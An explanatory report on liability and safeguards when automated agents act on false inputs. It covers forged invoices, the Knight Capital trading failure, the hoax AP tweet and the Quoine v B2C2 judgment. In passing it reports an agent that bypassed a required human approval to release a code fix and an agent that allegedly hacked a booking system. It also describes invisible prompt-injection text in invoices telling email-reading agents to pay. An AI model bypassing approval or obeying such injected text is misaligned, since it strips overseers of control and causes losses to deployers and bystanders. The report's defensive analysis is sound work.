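# Liability and safeguards when AI agents act on false or unverified inputs

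## How a false input becomes a harmful act, and who may have to pay

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to pay bills, place trades, change code and answer customers. Agents rely on inputs such as emails, price feeds, files and instructions. When an input is false, an agent can cause harm while doing exactly the task its owner gave it. If someone loses money or data as a result, the law has to settle who must compensate them. No comprehensive liability regime for such agents exists yet, and apparently no court has decided a case directly on this question, according to Solicitors Journal. Lawyers therefore rely on older law on contracts, negligence, defective products and payments.

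### One forged invoice, from source to loss

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its incoming bills. A criminal sends an email under the chief executive's name, approving "the invoice below". The fake invoice charges just under $50,000 for a year's subscription to business software and lists a bank account the criminal controls. Below it is a fake forwarded conversation in which the chief executive and the supplier's president discuss the purchase. The agent reads the payee, amount and account number, finds an approval in the chief executive's name, and sends the transfer. The money is gone by the time the company's bookkeeper asks about the subscription.

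Everything in this story except the agent comes from a real campaign. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million such emails between August 3 and 5. They targeted human accounts staff and presented the software firm ServiceNow as the supplier. A careful reader could find that the sender's display name did not match the address, that the "forwarded" messages lacked the usual headers, and that the criminals had registered the lookalike ServiceNow domain only on July 31. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, other criminals added invisible text addressed to email-reading agents to invoices of about $88,000.

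A source supplies a false input, the agent treats it as true and acts on it, and the act causes a loss. The forger controls only the start of this sequence. The company decided that its agent could pay a new account on the basis of an email, and the agent's maker decided how readily the software would accept an email as true.

### Five kinds of false input

Forgery is only one way for an input to be untrue. The same payment could go wrong in at least four others.

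| Kind | What is untrue about it | How it could happen with an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | An honest source made a mistake | The supplier types $50,000 instead of $5,000 |
| Stale | It was true once | The account number on file belongs to a bank the supplier has since left |
| Forged | Somebody made it up, or altered it, to deceive | A criminal invents the invoice |
| Injected | Somebody planted text for the agent to treat as an instruction | A hidden line in the invoice directs the agent to pay without asking |
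| Assumed | Nobody supplied it; the agent filled a gap | The agent takes the goods as delivered because a bill has come |

The kind of false input matters because a check that catches one kind can miss another. Confirming that a message came from the supplier doesn't reveal a typing error the supplier made. It doesn't help with an assumption either, since there is no message to check.

False inputs can also be mixed with true ones. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes a wire transfer in which the supplier and invoice were real and the amount matched the contract. Only the bank account had changed, because of an email sent from the managing director's own address that mentioned a real conversation between the director and the recipient. The email would have passed a check of the sender's address. Nobody made a phone call to confirm the change, which would probably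 have exposed the fraud.

### The parties

The *source* supplies the input and may be honest. An *attacker* deliberately forges, injects or tampers with an input. The *developer* builds the model or the agent software. Often several companies share this role, with one training the model, another supplying the tools through which it acts, and a third assembling the product. The *deployer* puts the agent into use and gives it access to accounts or systems. The *user* gives it tasks, and may be an employee of the deployer or a private customer. The *counterparty* is the other party to the transaction, such as Hardy's real supplier, who is still waiting for the money.

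That leaves the *injured stranger*, who had no dealings with any of them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a small Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person had not agreed to any terms of use and had no say in what the agent could do.

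Responsibility for a harm should depend largely on who could have prevented it. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of over 20 lawyers, considers what each party controls. Model developers shape the system's basic behaviour but see little of how customers will use it. Deployers know how it will be used and set its permissions, but cannot retrain the model. The paper's annex also lists an outsider who gives wrong information to a company that uses an agent, so even an honest source can be at fault. Responsibility is harder to divide in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of language-model agents that obeyed the wrong people, found that responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs.

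### What verification, limits and human approval each do

A simple model shows where a safeguard takes effect:

expected loss = number of false inputs × chance the agent acts on one × actions before it is stopped × loss per action

Three safeguards recur in the cases that follow. *Verification* means checking that an input is true, or that it comes from the source it names, before the agent acts on it. A *limit* is a cap, enforced outside the agent, on how much, how fast or how far the agent may act. *Human approval* means that a person must confirm an action before it takes effect.

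If a company's agent receives 40 false invoices a year, acts on 5% of them, and each time makes three payments of $50,000 to the same false account before the monthly accounts reveal the problem, the company pays out 40 × 0.05 × 3 × $50,000, or $300,000 a year. The invoice size follows Microsoft's campaign, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Safeguard | Chance of acting | Actions before the stop | Loss per action | Expected yearly loss |
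|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Verification: a call to a known number before paying any new account | 0.5% | 3 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Limit on size: $10,000 a payment | 5% | 3 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Limit on count: one payment to a new account each month | 5% | 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Human approval by someone who catches four in five | 1% | 3 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
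| Human approval by someone who catches one in five | 4% | 3 | $50,000 | $240,000 |

Verification and approval reduce the chance that the agent acts on a false input. Limits don't change that chance, but they reduce the resulting harm. They work for all five kinds of false input because nobody has to notice that anything is false, though they also delay genuine payments.

An attacker can adapt to a poorly designed limit. If the cap is $10,000 a payment, the attacker replaces each $50,000 invoice with five for $10,000. The count rises from three to fifteen, and the expected loss returns to $300,000. A cap on the total paid to any new account prevents this.

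Human approval also has weaknesses. IMDA's group accepted that meaningful human review gets harder to sustain as agents work faster, and suggested keeping it for the more significant decisions. One member described an agent that had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. An approval rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is of little use, so the payment system or code repository needs to enforce it.

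With verification, both limits and the attentive approver, the expected loss in the model is $400. That figure comes from multiplying the safeguards together, which assumes that the checks fail independently, and they may not. An approver who looks at the same forged conversation that misled the agent will often make the same mistake. Microsoft's million emails, for example, were written to fool people.

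None of the three safeguards reduces the first factor, the number of false inputs, which is enormous. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attacks by business email compromise, the industry's term for this kind of impersonation, in the first quarter of 2026. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the losses from it in 2025 at $3 billion. The two figures cover different years and different victims, so any calculation that combines them is rough. But if each successful fraud took $50,000, 60,000 of them would account for the whole $3 billion, which is about one success for every 700 attacks at Microsoft's rate. Criminals can profit from a very low success rate, so an agent that is right 99% of the time may still be a good target.

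### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

In most legal systems, only a legal person can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. Legal persons include human beings, companies and other bodies that the law recognises as such, but not software. Software also owns no property, so it could not pay damages even if a court ruled against it.

Courts look to the people and companies behind the software when deciding who is liable. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong statements about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes the decision as a sign that companies will be held responsible for AI tools they chose to deploy. A California statute goes further and bars the defence that the AI acted on its own.

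Attribution means attaching the act to a person, and two familiar doctrines for doing this are hard to apply to AI agents. One is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs and therefore requires an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in July 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises its view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, though an employer can be for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using one.

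The other is the law of agency, which binds a principal to what an agent does on the principal's behalf. In this older legal sense, an "agent" is a person who has consented to act, but American lawyers also apply the law's tests to software. Frankfurt Kurnit sets out three tests. Actual authority exists if the deployer permitted the act, through instructions, settings or a habit of letting such acts pass. Apparent authority exists if the deployer's conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. Ratification occurs when the deployer knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act.

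IMDA's group thought the hard cases were those where an agent departs from its instructions, because no human intention then lies behind the act. False inputs mostly raise an easier problem. If a company tells its agent to pay approved invoices and the agent pays something that only looks like one, the agent is still acting on the company's instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent in a complaints system acts within its configured scope on a poisoned instruction and refunds someone who is owed nothing. On that analysis, a court would probably treat the system as the deployer's instrument and the deployer as bound by what it did.

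### The legal routes

In the invoice case, the company whose account lost $50,000 bears the loss if nothing more happens. Each legal route is a way to shift the loss to someone else or to punish someone for it.

If the parties have a *contract*, it applies first. It can settle in advance who bears the loss from a bad payment, and it can also limit the damage. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases weekly and negotiates a right to reverse any of them within the week. But the stronger party usually writes the terms, and IMDA's group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk. Some statutes restrict such disclaimers. A contract also generally binds only those who made it, so it does not help the person bumped from the fitness class.

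*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable type of loss. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce thinks that developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users of AI are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks developers of general-purpose models are mostly not liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that the remaining gaps in liability mainly involve model developers.

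A forged invoice is hard to place under either of two Taskforce conclusions, because a criminal lied and an agent acted autonomously. Under the first, as Whittaker reports it, the companies that built and deployed an AI system will usually escape liability when a criminal misuses it, unless the danger was obvious. Under the second, they will usually have to pay when the system causes harm by acting autonomously, provided the harm was foreseeable. The defendant will call the crime a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but argues that a developer who carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share the liability. Foreseeability probably helps the claimant too, because the law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the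 exact way it happened. Invoice fraud is so common that a deployer would struggle to call a payment to a fraudster unforeseeable.

Negligence law offers victims no compensation when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did harm. The usual proposal for that gap is *strict product liability*, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the damage and the victim need not prove carelessness. Supporters in IMDA's group liked the quicker compensation. Critics objected that it would treat firms that invest in safeguards the same as firms that do not. English product liability law covers AI built into physical products but probably not pure software, while a new EU directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they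 see AI as socially useful.

*Payment rules* are the statutes and network terms that divide the loss from a bad payment between the payer, the banks and the merchant. The division depends largely on whether the payer authorised the payment, and a company may struggle to argue that it didn't when its own agent sent the money using the company's credentials. Better records solve only part of this problem. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's protocol for agent payments can show what information each participant received, but does not help a customer whose agent bought something the customer never approved.

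Through *regulation*, public authorities can fine a firm or order it to change its practices. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties under the EU's AI Act. Financial regulators focus on the deployer. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority tells bank boards and senior managers that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". A fine does not in itself repay the victim. Solicitors Journal also points out that accountability to a regulator may bear on who is liable without deciding it.

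*Criminal law* punishes the forger first, if the police can find one. It can also apply to those who run agents, because an agent may enter a system using a permission that turns out to be insufficient. In March 2026 a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, under an anti-hacking statute that allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. Comet had logged in to Amazon accounts with the customers' permission. The court thought Amazon was likely to succeed in showing that the agent also needed Amazon's permission, and the case went to a federal appeals court.

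## Knight Capital and the false AP tweet: limits on automated trading

Stockbrokers dealt with software that acts on false inputs long before language-model agents existed. Trading programs place orders in fractions of a second, so no person can approve each one, and a program that stops to check the news may trade too late. Financial regulators therefore rely heavily on limits on automated trading. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost $460 million after about 45 minutes of unwanted trading because it had not connected its limits to the software that sent its orders. Nearly nine months later, a false AP tweet briefly moved the whole US stock market, and limits were of little use in that case.

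### The false tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers who had broken into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) posted, "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The public broadcaster KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. AP disowned the tweet at 1:12 p.m., according to its own story (Associated Press, 2013). Trading charts in the blogger Brown's *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show that prices started to fall about two minutes after the tweet and had recovered within six. Most of the $136.5 billion was therefore a loss only on paper, but people who sold near the bottom lost real money to those who bought from them.

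It is uncertain how much of the crash algorithms caused. The Wall Street Journal reported that programs scanning news feeds treated the tweet as true, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*. But the University at Buffalo (2015), describing later research, says nobody knows for sure what caused the crash, though many analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs trade at great speed and take signals from social media. Dennis Dick, a trader quoted in The Gazette's *Wall St cuts gains, then bounces back after bogus AP tweet* (2013), instead said that high-frequency firms cancel their standing orders when alarming news appears, leaving so few buyers that even modest selling pushes prices down. A firm can cancel its orders simply because it is unsure whether the tweet is true.

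Brown's timing fits Dick's explanation slightly better, since two minutes is a very long delay for a program that sells on a tweet alone, but that timing is one person's reading of a chart.

Verification could have exposed the false tweet. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, which supplies stories to other newsrooms. A program that compared the tweet with the wire would have found no match. Waiting five minutes for the correction would also have worked, but that delay could have been very expensive if the explosions had been real.

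### Knight's reused flag

Knight's false input came from inside the firm. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router was much simpler than a modern AI agent, but it too acted without a person directing each step. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

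The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Orders could carry a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight's programmers reused it to switch on the new function. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. After that, "yes" switched on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The flag was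 a stale input because the eighth server still acted on its old meaning.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing Knight staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, 212 customer orders reached the defective code. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

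Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

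Knight bore that loss itself, but some other traders lost too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, so some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its own loss. The penalty went to the US Treasury, not to the traders who got worse prices.

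### The market access rule

The SEC penalized Knight for breaking Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, which had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed. Only certain firms can send orders straight to an exchange, and everyone else trades through them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the rule, applies it both to brokers that trade for themselves and to those that let customers use their connection. The rule is meant to put limits at the last point where a firm can refuse an order before it reaches the market.

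The full text is in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. Its main requirements, set against the SEC's findings on Knight, are these:

| What the broker must do | What Knight had on August 1, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, with no connection to the software sending the orders |
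| Reject erroneous orders: those with an abnormal price or size, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | A price cap that didn't cover orders received before the market opened, and no check of the orders leaving the router against those entering it |
| Keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control | The SEC found no violation on this point |
| Review the controls at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that they comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is a weaker statement |

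The third requirement matters most when a customer uses its own software. A broker may delegate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. It can't delegate the financial limits at all.

Human oversight of the sort Knight had can't stop software that makes nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had a tool that tracked its positions, and senior staff saw a large volume building up when the market opened. But the tool raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. On busy days it also lagged and gave inaccurate figures.

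### What a cap would have saved

The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate. Knight ended with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, bought and sold together, and lost $460 million on them, or about 6.9%. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and each minute cost about $10 million. For a cap on the total position, then:

loss under a cap ≈ cap × 6.9%

| Limit, if the router had enforced it | When it takes effect | Estimated loss | Saved |
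|---|---|---|---|
| Total position of $2 million (Knight's own figure) | Within 1 second | $0.14 million | Nearly everything |
| Total position of $100 million | After 41 seconds | $7 million | $453 million |
| Total position of $1 billion | After 7 minutes | $69 million | $391 million |
| Shutdown after 5 minutes | After 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 100 trades a second, with no shutdown | At once | $31 million | $429 million |
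| 1,000 shares an order | Hardly ever | About $460 million | Almost nothing |

Knight's average trade was only about 99 shares, so each order probably looked harmless, and a cap on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of them through. The problem was their combined size. The per-payment cap in the invoice example had the same weakness, although nobody was attacking Knight.

The estimates for the position caps are probably too high, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it and a smaller position would have cost less to close. But the $2 million cap may have been impractical. The account also held positions from other parts of the business, and at a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading, a cap that low might have blocked legitimate orders on ordinary days.

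A simpler safeguard was available. If the router had compared the shares already traded with the number the customer ordered, it would have stopped each of the 212 orders at the right quantity, and Knight would have lost almost nothing. This check would have verified whether each order was still open, using a record Knight already had.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches

Exchanges have their own limits, which apply no matter who made the mistake. A *circuit breaker* halts trading across the market. In the United States, for most of the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. *Price bands* block trades in a single stock that are too far from its average price over the previous five minutes, usually more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays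 at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. A *kill switch* cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones.

None of these limits was likely to stop the drop that followed the false AP tweet. The Gazette describes the drop as cutting into the day's gains. The circuit breaker measures declines from the previous close, so a drop that only reduced those gains would not count.

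The price bands took effect in April 2013, after Knight's failure. They might have paused trading in some of the 37 stocks that moved most, but because a band follows the recent average price, a 10% move spread over 45 minutes would not necessarily trigger it. A kill switch would have helped far more, if someone had been ready to use it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system.

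EU rules specify the limits a firm must have in more detail than the American rule does. They require investment firms that trade by algorithm to set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and caps on the number of messages sent and on how often a strategy can repeat itself. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how supervisors expect firms to apply these limits. A "hard block" stops an order, and traders must not be able to override it or get around it by splitting the order. A "soft block" is a warning at a lower threshold, which a trader may dismiss.

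ESMA's guidance also covers almost exactly what happened at Knight. Besides checking each child order against a limit, a firm should check that the child orders together don't exceed the parent order, to prevent a program from looping. ESMA wrote the guidance after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022 led it to review firms' practices with national regulators. Most firms had such controls but had not always implemented them robustly.

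### What a limit cannot do

A limit doesn't show whether the input was true. A position cap would have stopped Knight's router, but no one would have learned from it that one server had the wrong code, and the router could have made the same mistake the next morning. Knight had already had a similar warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by making that desk's system stop quoting after a trade and by adding the test data to a checklist. It didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it still had no way to test whether they were relying on stale data. The SEC faulted Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred.

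Limits also stop correct trades. Suppose a fund's program had read the AP tweet and started to sell. A cap on its sales would have protected the fund from the hoax, but it would also have kept the fund from selling after a real attack, when it most needed to sell quickly. Firms that set such a cap have to estimate how often alarming signals are false and how much a missed trade costs compared with a mistaken one. ESMA therefore tells firms to base their limits on their own risk tolerance and on market conditions, and to keep revising them.

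When many firms rely on the same false signal, each can stay within its own limits while prices fall across the market. Quite possibly every firm stayed within its limits on April 23, 2013. Broker-level caps are designed for an error at a single firm, like Knight's. They also do little against someone who deliberately feeds false prices to a program and keeps each trade within its cap.

### How regulators treat AI trading agents

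European regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. ESMA considers trading algorithmic whenever software decides any feature of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, but not if it only routes the order. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader approves the order before it goes out, so the required limits still apply. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying. The EU's AI Act adds little to these rules, since it doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk.

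AI affects how firms should choose their limits. Some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional software turns into orders, often without human involvement. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of signals such a system could produce when they set their limits. This is a sensible response to false inputs, because the limit then has to allow for the worst signal as well as the usual one. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, took this up in April 2026 in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*. It announced that it would ask a number of firms for their annual self-assessments and that it expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable.

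Guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, has become stricter within a year. In December 2025, FINRA's *GenAI* listed points that firms "may wish to consider", such as where to put human oversight and how to restrict what an agent can do. Its next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, is more concrete. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

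Some brokers' customers already give their agents much more freedom. In May 2026 the brokerage app Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice, which can buy and sell shares without the customer approving each trade. The Information reports that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. The main safeguard is that each agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money deposited there. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and gives them a button to disconnect the agent, which serves as a kill switch if they notice a problem in time. It also warns in its disclosures that agents may act on outdated information and may be hard to stop in real time.

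Knight bore its own loss, whereas Robinhood's terms make the customer assume all risk for the agent's orders. Robinhood also states that it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit the agents. In June 2026 seven members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's legal duties. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information or social media rumours, both of which would describe the false AP tweet.

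The market access rule makes no exception for orders that come from software, so whichever broker passes an agent's order to the exchange must still apply its limits, whatever the customer has agreed to. But those limits are meant to protect the broker and the market. An agent that acts on a false report can lose its owner's whole deposit through a series of modest orders without ever reaching the limits.

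## Quoine v B2C2: contracts made by programs at a mistaken price

Once a program has traded on a false input, limits can no longer prevent the trade, and the loser can only try to undo the contract or make someone else pay. The leading case on undoing such a contract is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate before any human knew of it. Four judges held that the trades were binding, while the fifth, Lord Mance, would have let the losing side undo them.

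### How the price went wrong

Quoine ran an exchange where users traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its Quoter program collected prices from four outside exchanges and used them to place Quoine's own orders, which accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades.

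On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons but forgot to update the Quoter program, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine didn't notice, because the alert for this kind of failure was switched off. Over the next six days, ordinary trading used up most of the old orders.

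Two users, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange constantly checked whether borrowers could repay by calculating the cost of buying the ether back from sellers on its own order book. Late on April 19, so few sellers were left that both borrowers failed the check. The exchange then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, however high.

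Pulsar's first purchases cost about 0.039 bitcoin per ether, close to the market rate of 0.04. As the cheap offers ran out, the price climbed to 1 bitcoin. Then B2C2, an English market maker, offered ether at 10 bitcoin, again without human involvement.

B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped running if there were too few orders, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price. His first figure was close to infinity. He later lowered it to the equivalent of 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 to 10, partly so that the exchange wouldn't reject the order. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it.

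Quoine's software relied on an almost empty order book to value ether, and B2C2's software responded to the same lack of orders by using a price chosen ten months earlier. Both inputs were assumptions, not forgeries or typing errors, and neither program checked them against the outside market.

### One trade in numbers

Suppose the exchange buys one ether for Pulsar. At the market rate it pays 0.04 bitcoin, or about $48 at the $1,200 per bitcoin that B2C2's software used for its own checks. At the fallback price it pays 10 bitcoin, or $12,000. The same arithmetic applies to everything B2C2 sold that night:

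| | At the market rate | At the fallback price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 ether | 0.04 bitcoin ($48) | 10 bitcoin ($12,000) |
| Cost of the 309 ether B2C2 sold | 12.4 bitcoin ($15,000) | 3,092.5 bitcoin ($3.7 million) |
| Ether that Pulsar's 13.5 bitcoin could buy | 338 | 1.35 |

Pulsar's account held 13.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, that would have covered all the ether B2C2 sold, but at the fallback price it covered little more than one ether. The exchange had no check on balances, so it kept buying and took more than 3,000 bitcoin from the account. Quoine's chief technology officer, who had designed the system, accepted in court that this was poor design.

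B2C2's software immediately began selling the bitcoin on other exchanges. It had sold nearly a third when Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 then sued Quoine.

### Why Quoine had no right to reverse the trades

Quoine's contract with its users said that filling an order "is irreversible". Quoine argued that this term bound only the users, but the Court of Appeal held that it bound Quoine too.

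Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks before the trades, which said Quoine might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". All five judges held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't told users that their terms had changed. The majority thought the clause wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because they took it to cover prices garbled by a system failure, and B2C2's program had offered exactly the price Boonen chose. They also refused to read an unwritten right of cancellation into the contract, since it would have contradicted the written term.

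That left Quoine with one main argument, which was that the trades had never been binding contracts between B2C2 and the two borrowers.

### What does a program know?

A contract normally binds people who made it by mistake. One exception is *unilateral mistake*, where only one side is mistaken and the other knows or ought to know it. In Singapore, if one party is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other actually knows, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

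An earlier Singapore case shows how this works between humans. A shop accidentally advertised a $3,854 printer for $66, and a group of buyers who realised the price was wrong ordered hundreds. The courts refused to enforce the sales.

No human on either side of the Quoine trades knew about them until afterwards. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender. Because the program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, he considered what its programmer knew when writing it. The Court of Appeal agreed but also counted what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, knew at any time up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault on an exchange, leave a program running to profit from it, and still claim to have written the code innocently.

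The majority then found that Boonen neither knew nor should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and that he wasn't trying to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in an unusual market. He had never considered forced purchases for borrowers, and he didn't know that Quoine's order book was emptying. He did hope to profit in the unlikely event that someone accepted the price, which Thorley called opportunistic but not sinister. Thorley also rejected the suggestion that Boonen meant to manipulate the market. Such an intent would have made the case more like Mango Markets, the subject of the next section.

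The majority's second reason matters more for false inputs in general. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract. The judges compared this to a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because a third person has told the buyer something untrue. If the seller had no part in the falsehood and didn't know of it, the contract stands. Likewise, a company whose agent buys something because of a forged email would have to pay an honest seller, though it might have a claim against whoever supplied or passed on the false information.

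Quoine therefore owed B2C2 damages, with the amount to be decided at a later hearing. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since 2017. He left open whether Pulsar had a claim against Quoine for spending bitcoin that Pulsar didn't have.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance accepted that nobody had mistaken a term of the contract, so he turned to equity. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have attributed the trades to anything but a serious error. B2C2 itself had recognised such an error by 6:15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

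Boonen testified that when he first saw the trades, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Lord Mance said he can't have thought this for more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing like that had happened.

Lord Mance considered the majority's test almost impossible to satisfy. Boonen would have had to foresee these particular trades, or to believe in advance that every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. Courts don't require this of humans. If a buyer writes "per pound" instead of "per piece", a seller who knows the market sees the mistake immediately, and courts take that knowledge into account. Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", but on the majority's approach the state of the market becomes irrelevant merely because both sides used them.

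He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because most mistakes involve some carelessness and the same thing could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall after learning that it came from an error, if returning it would harm nobody. In an earlier English case, he had held that a car buyer who received a valuable number plate by mistake and refused to return it had to pay for it.

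The majority replied that the users had chosen to let programs make their contracts and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results. A court that gave them that chance afterwards would be judging whether the price was reasonable, which contract law normally leaves to the parties.

Lord Mance has the better argument about knowledge. The case against B2C2 would have been much stronger if a human there had watched the order book that night and entered the same offer, knowing that only a malfunction could explain a buyer at that price. It is odd that B2C2 should be less exposed to liability because its program was trading unattended.

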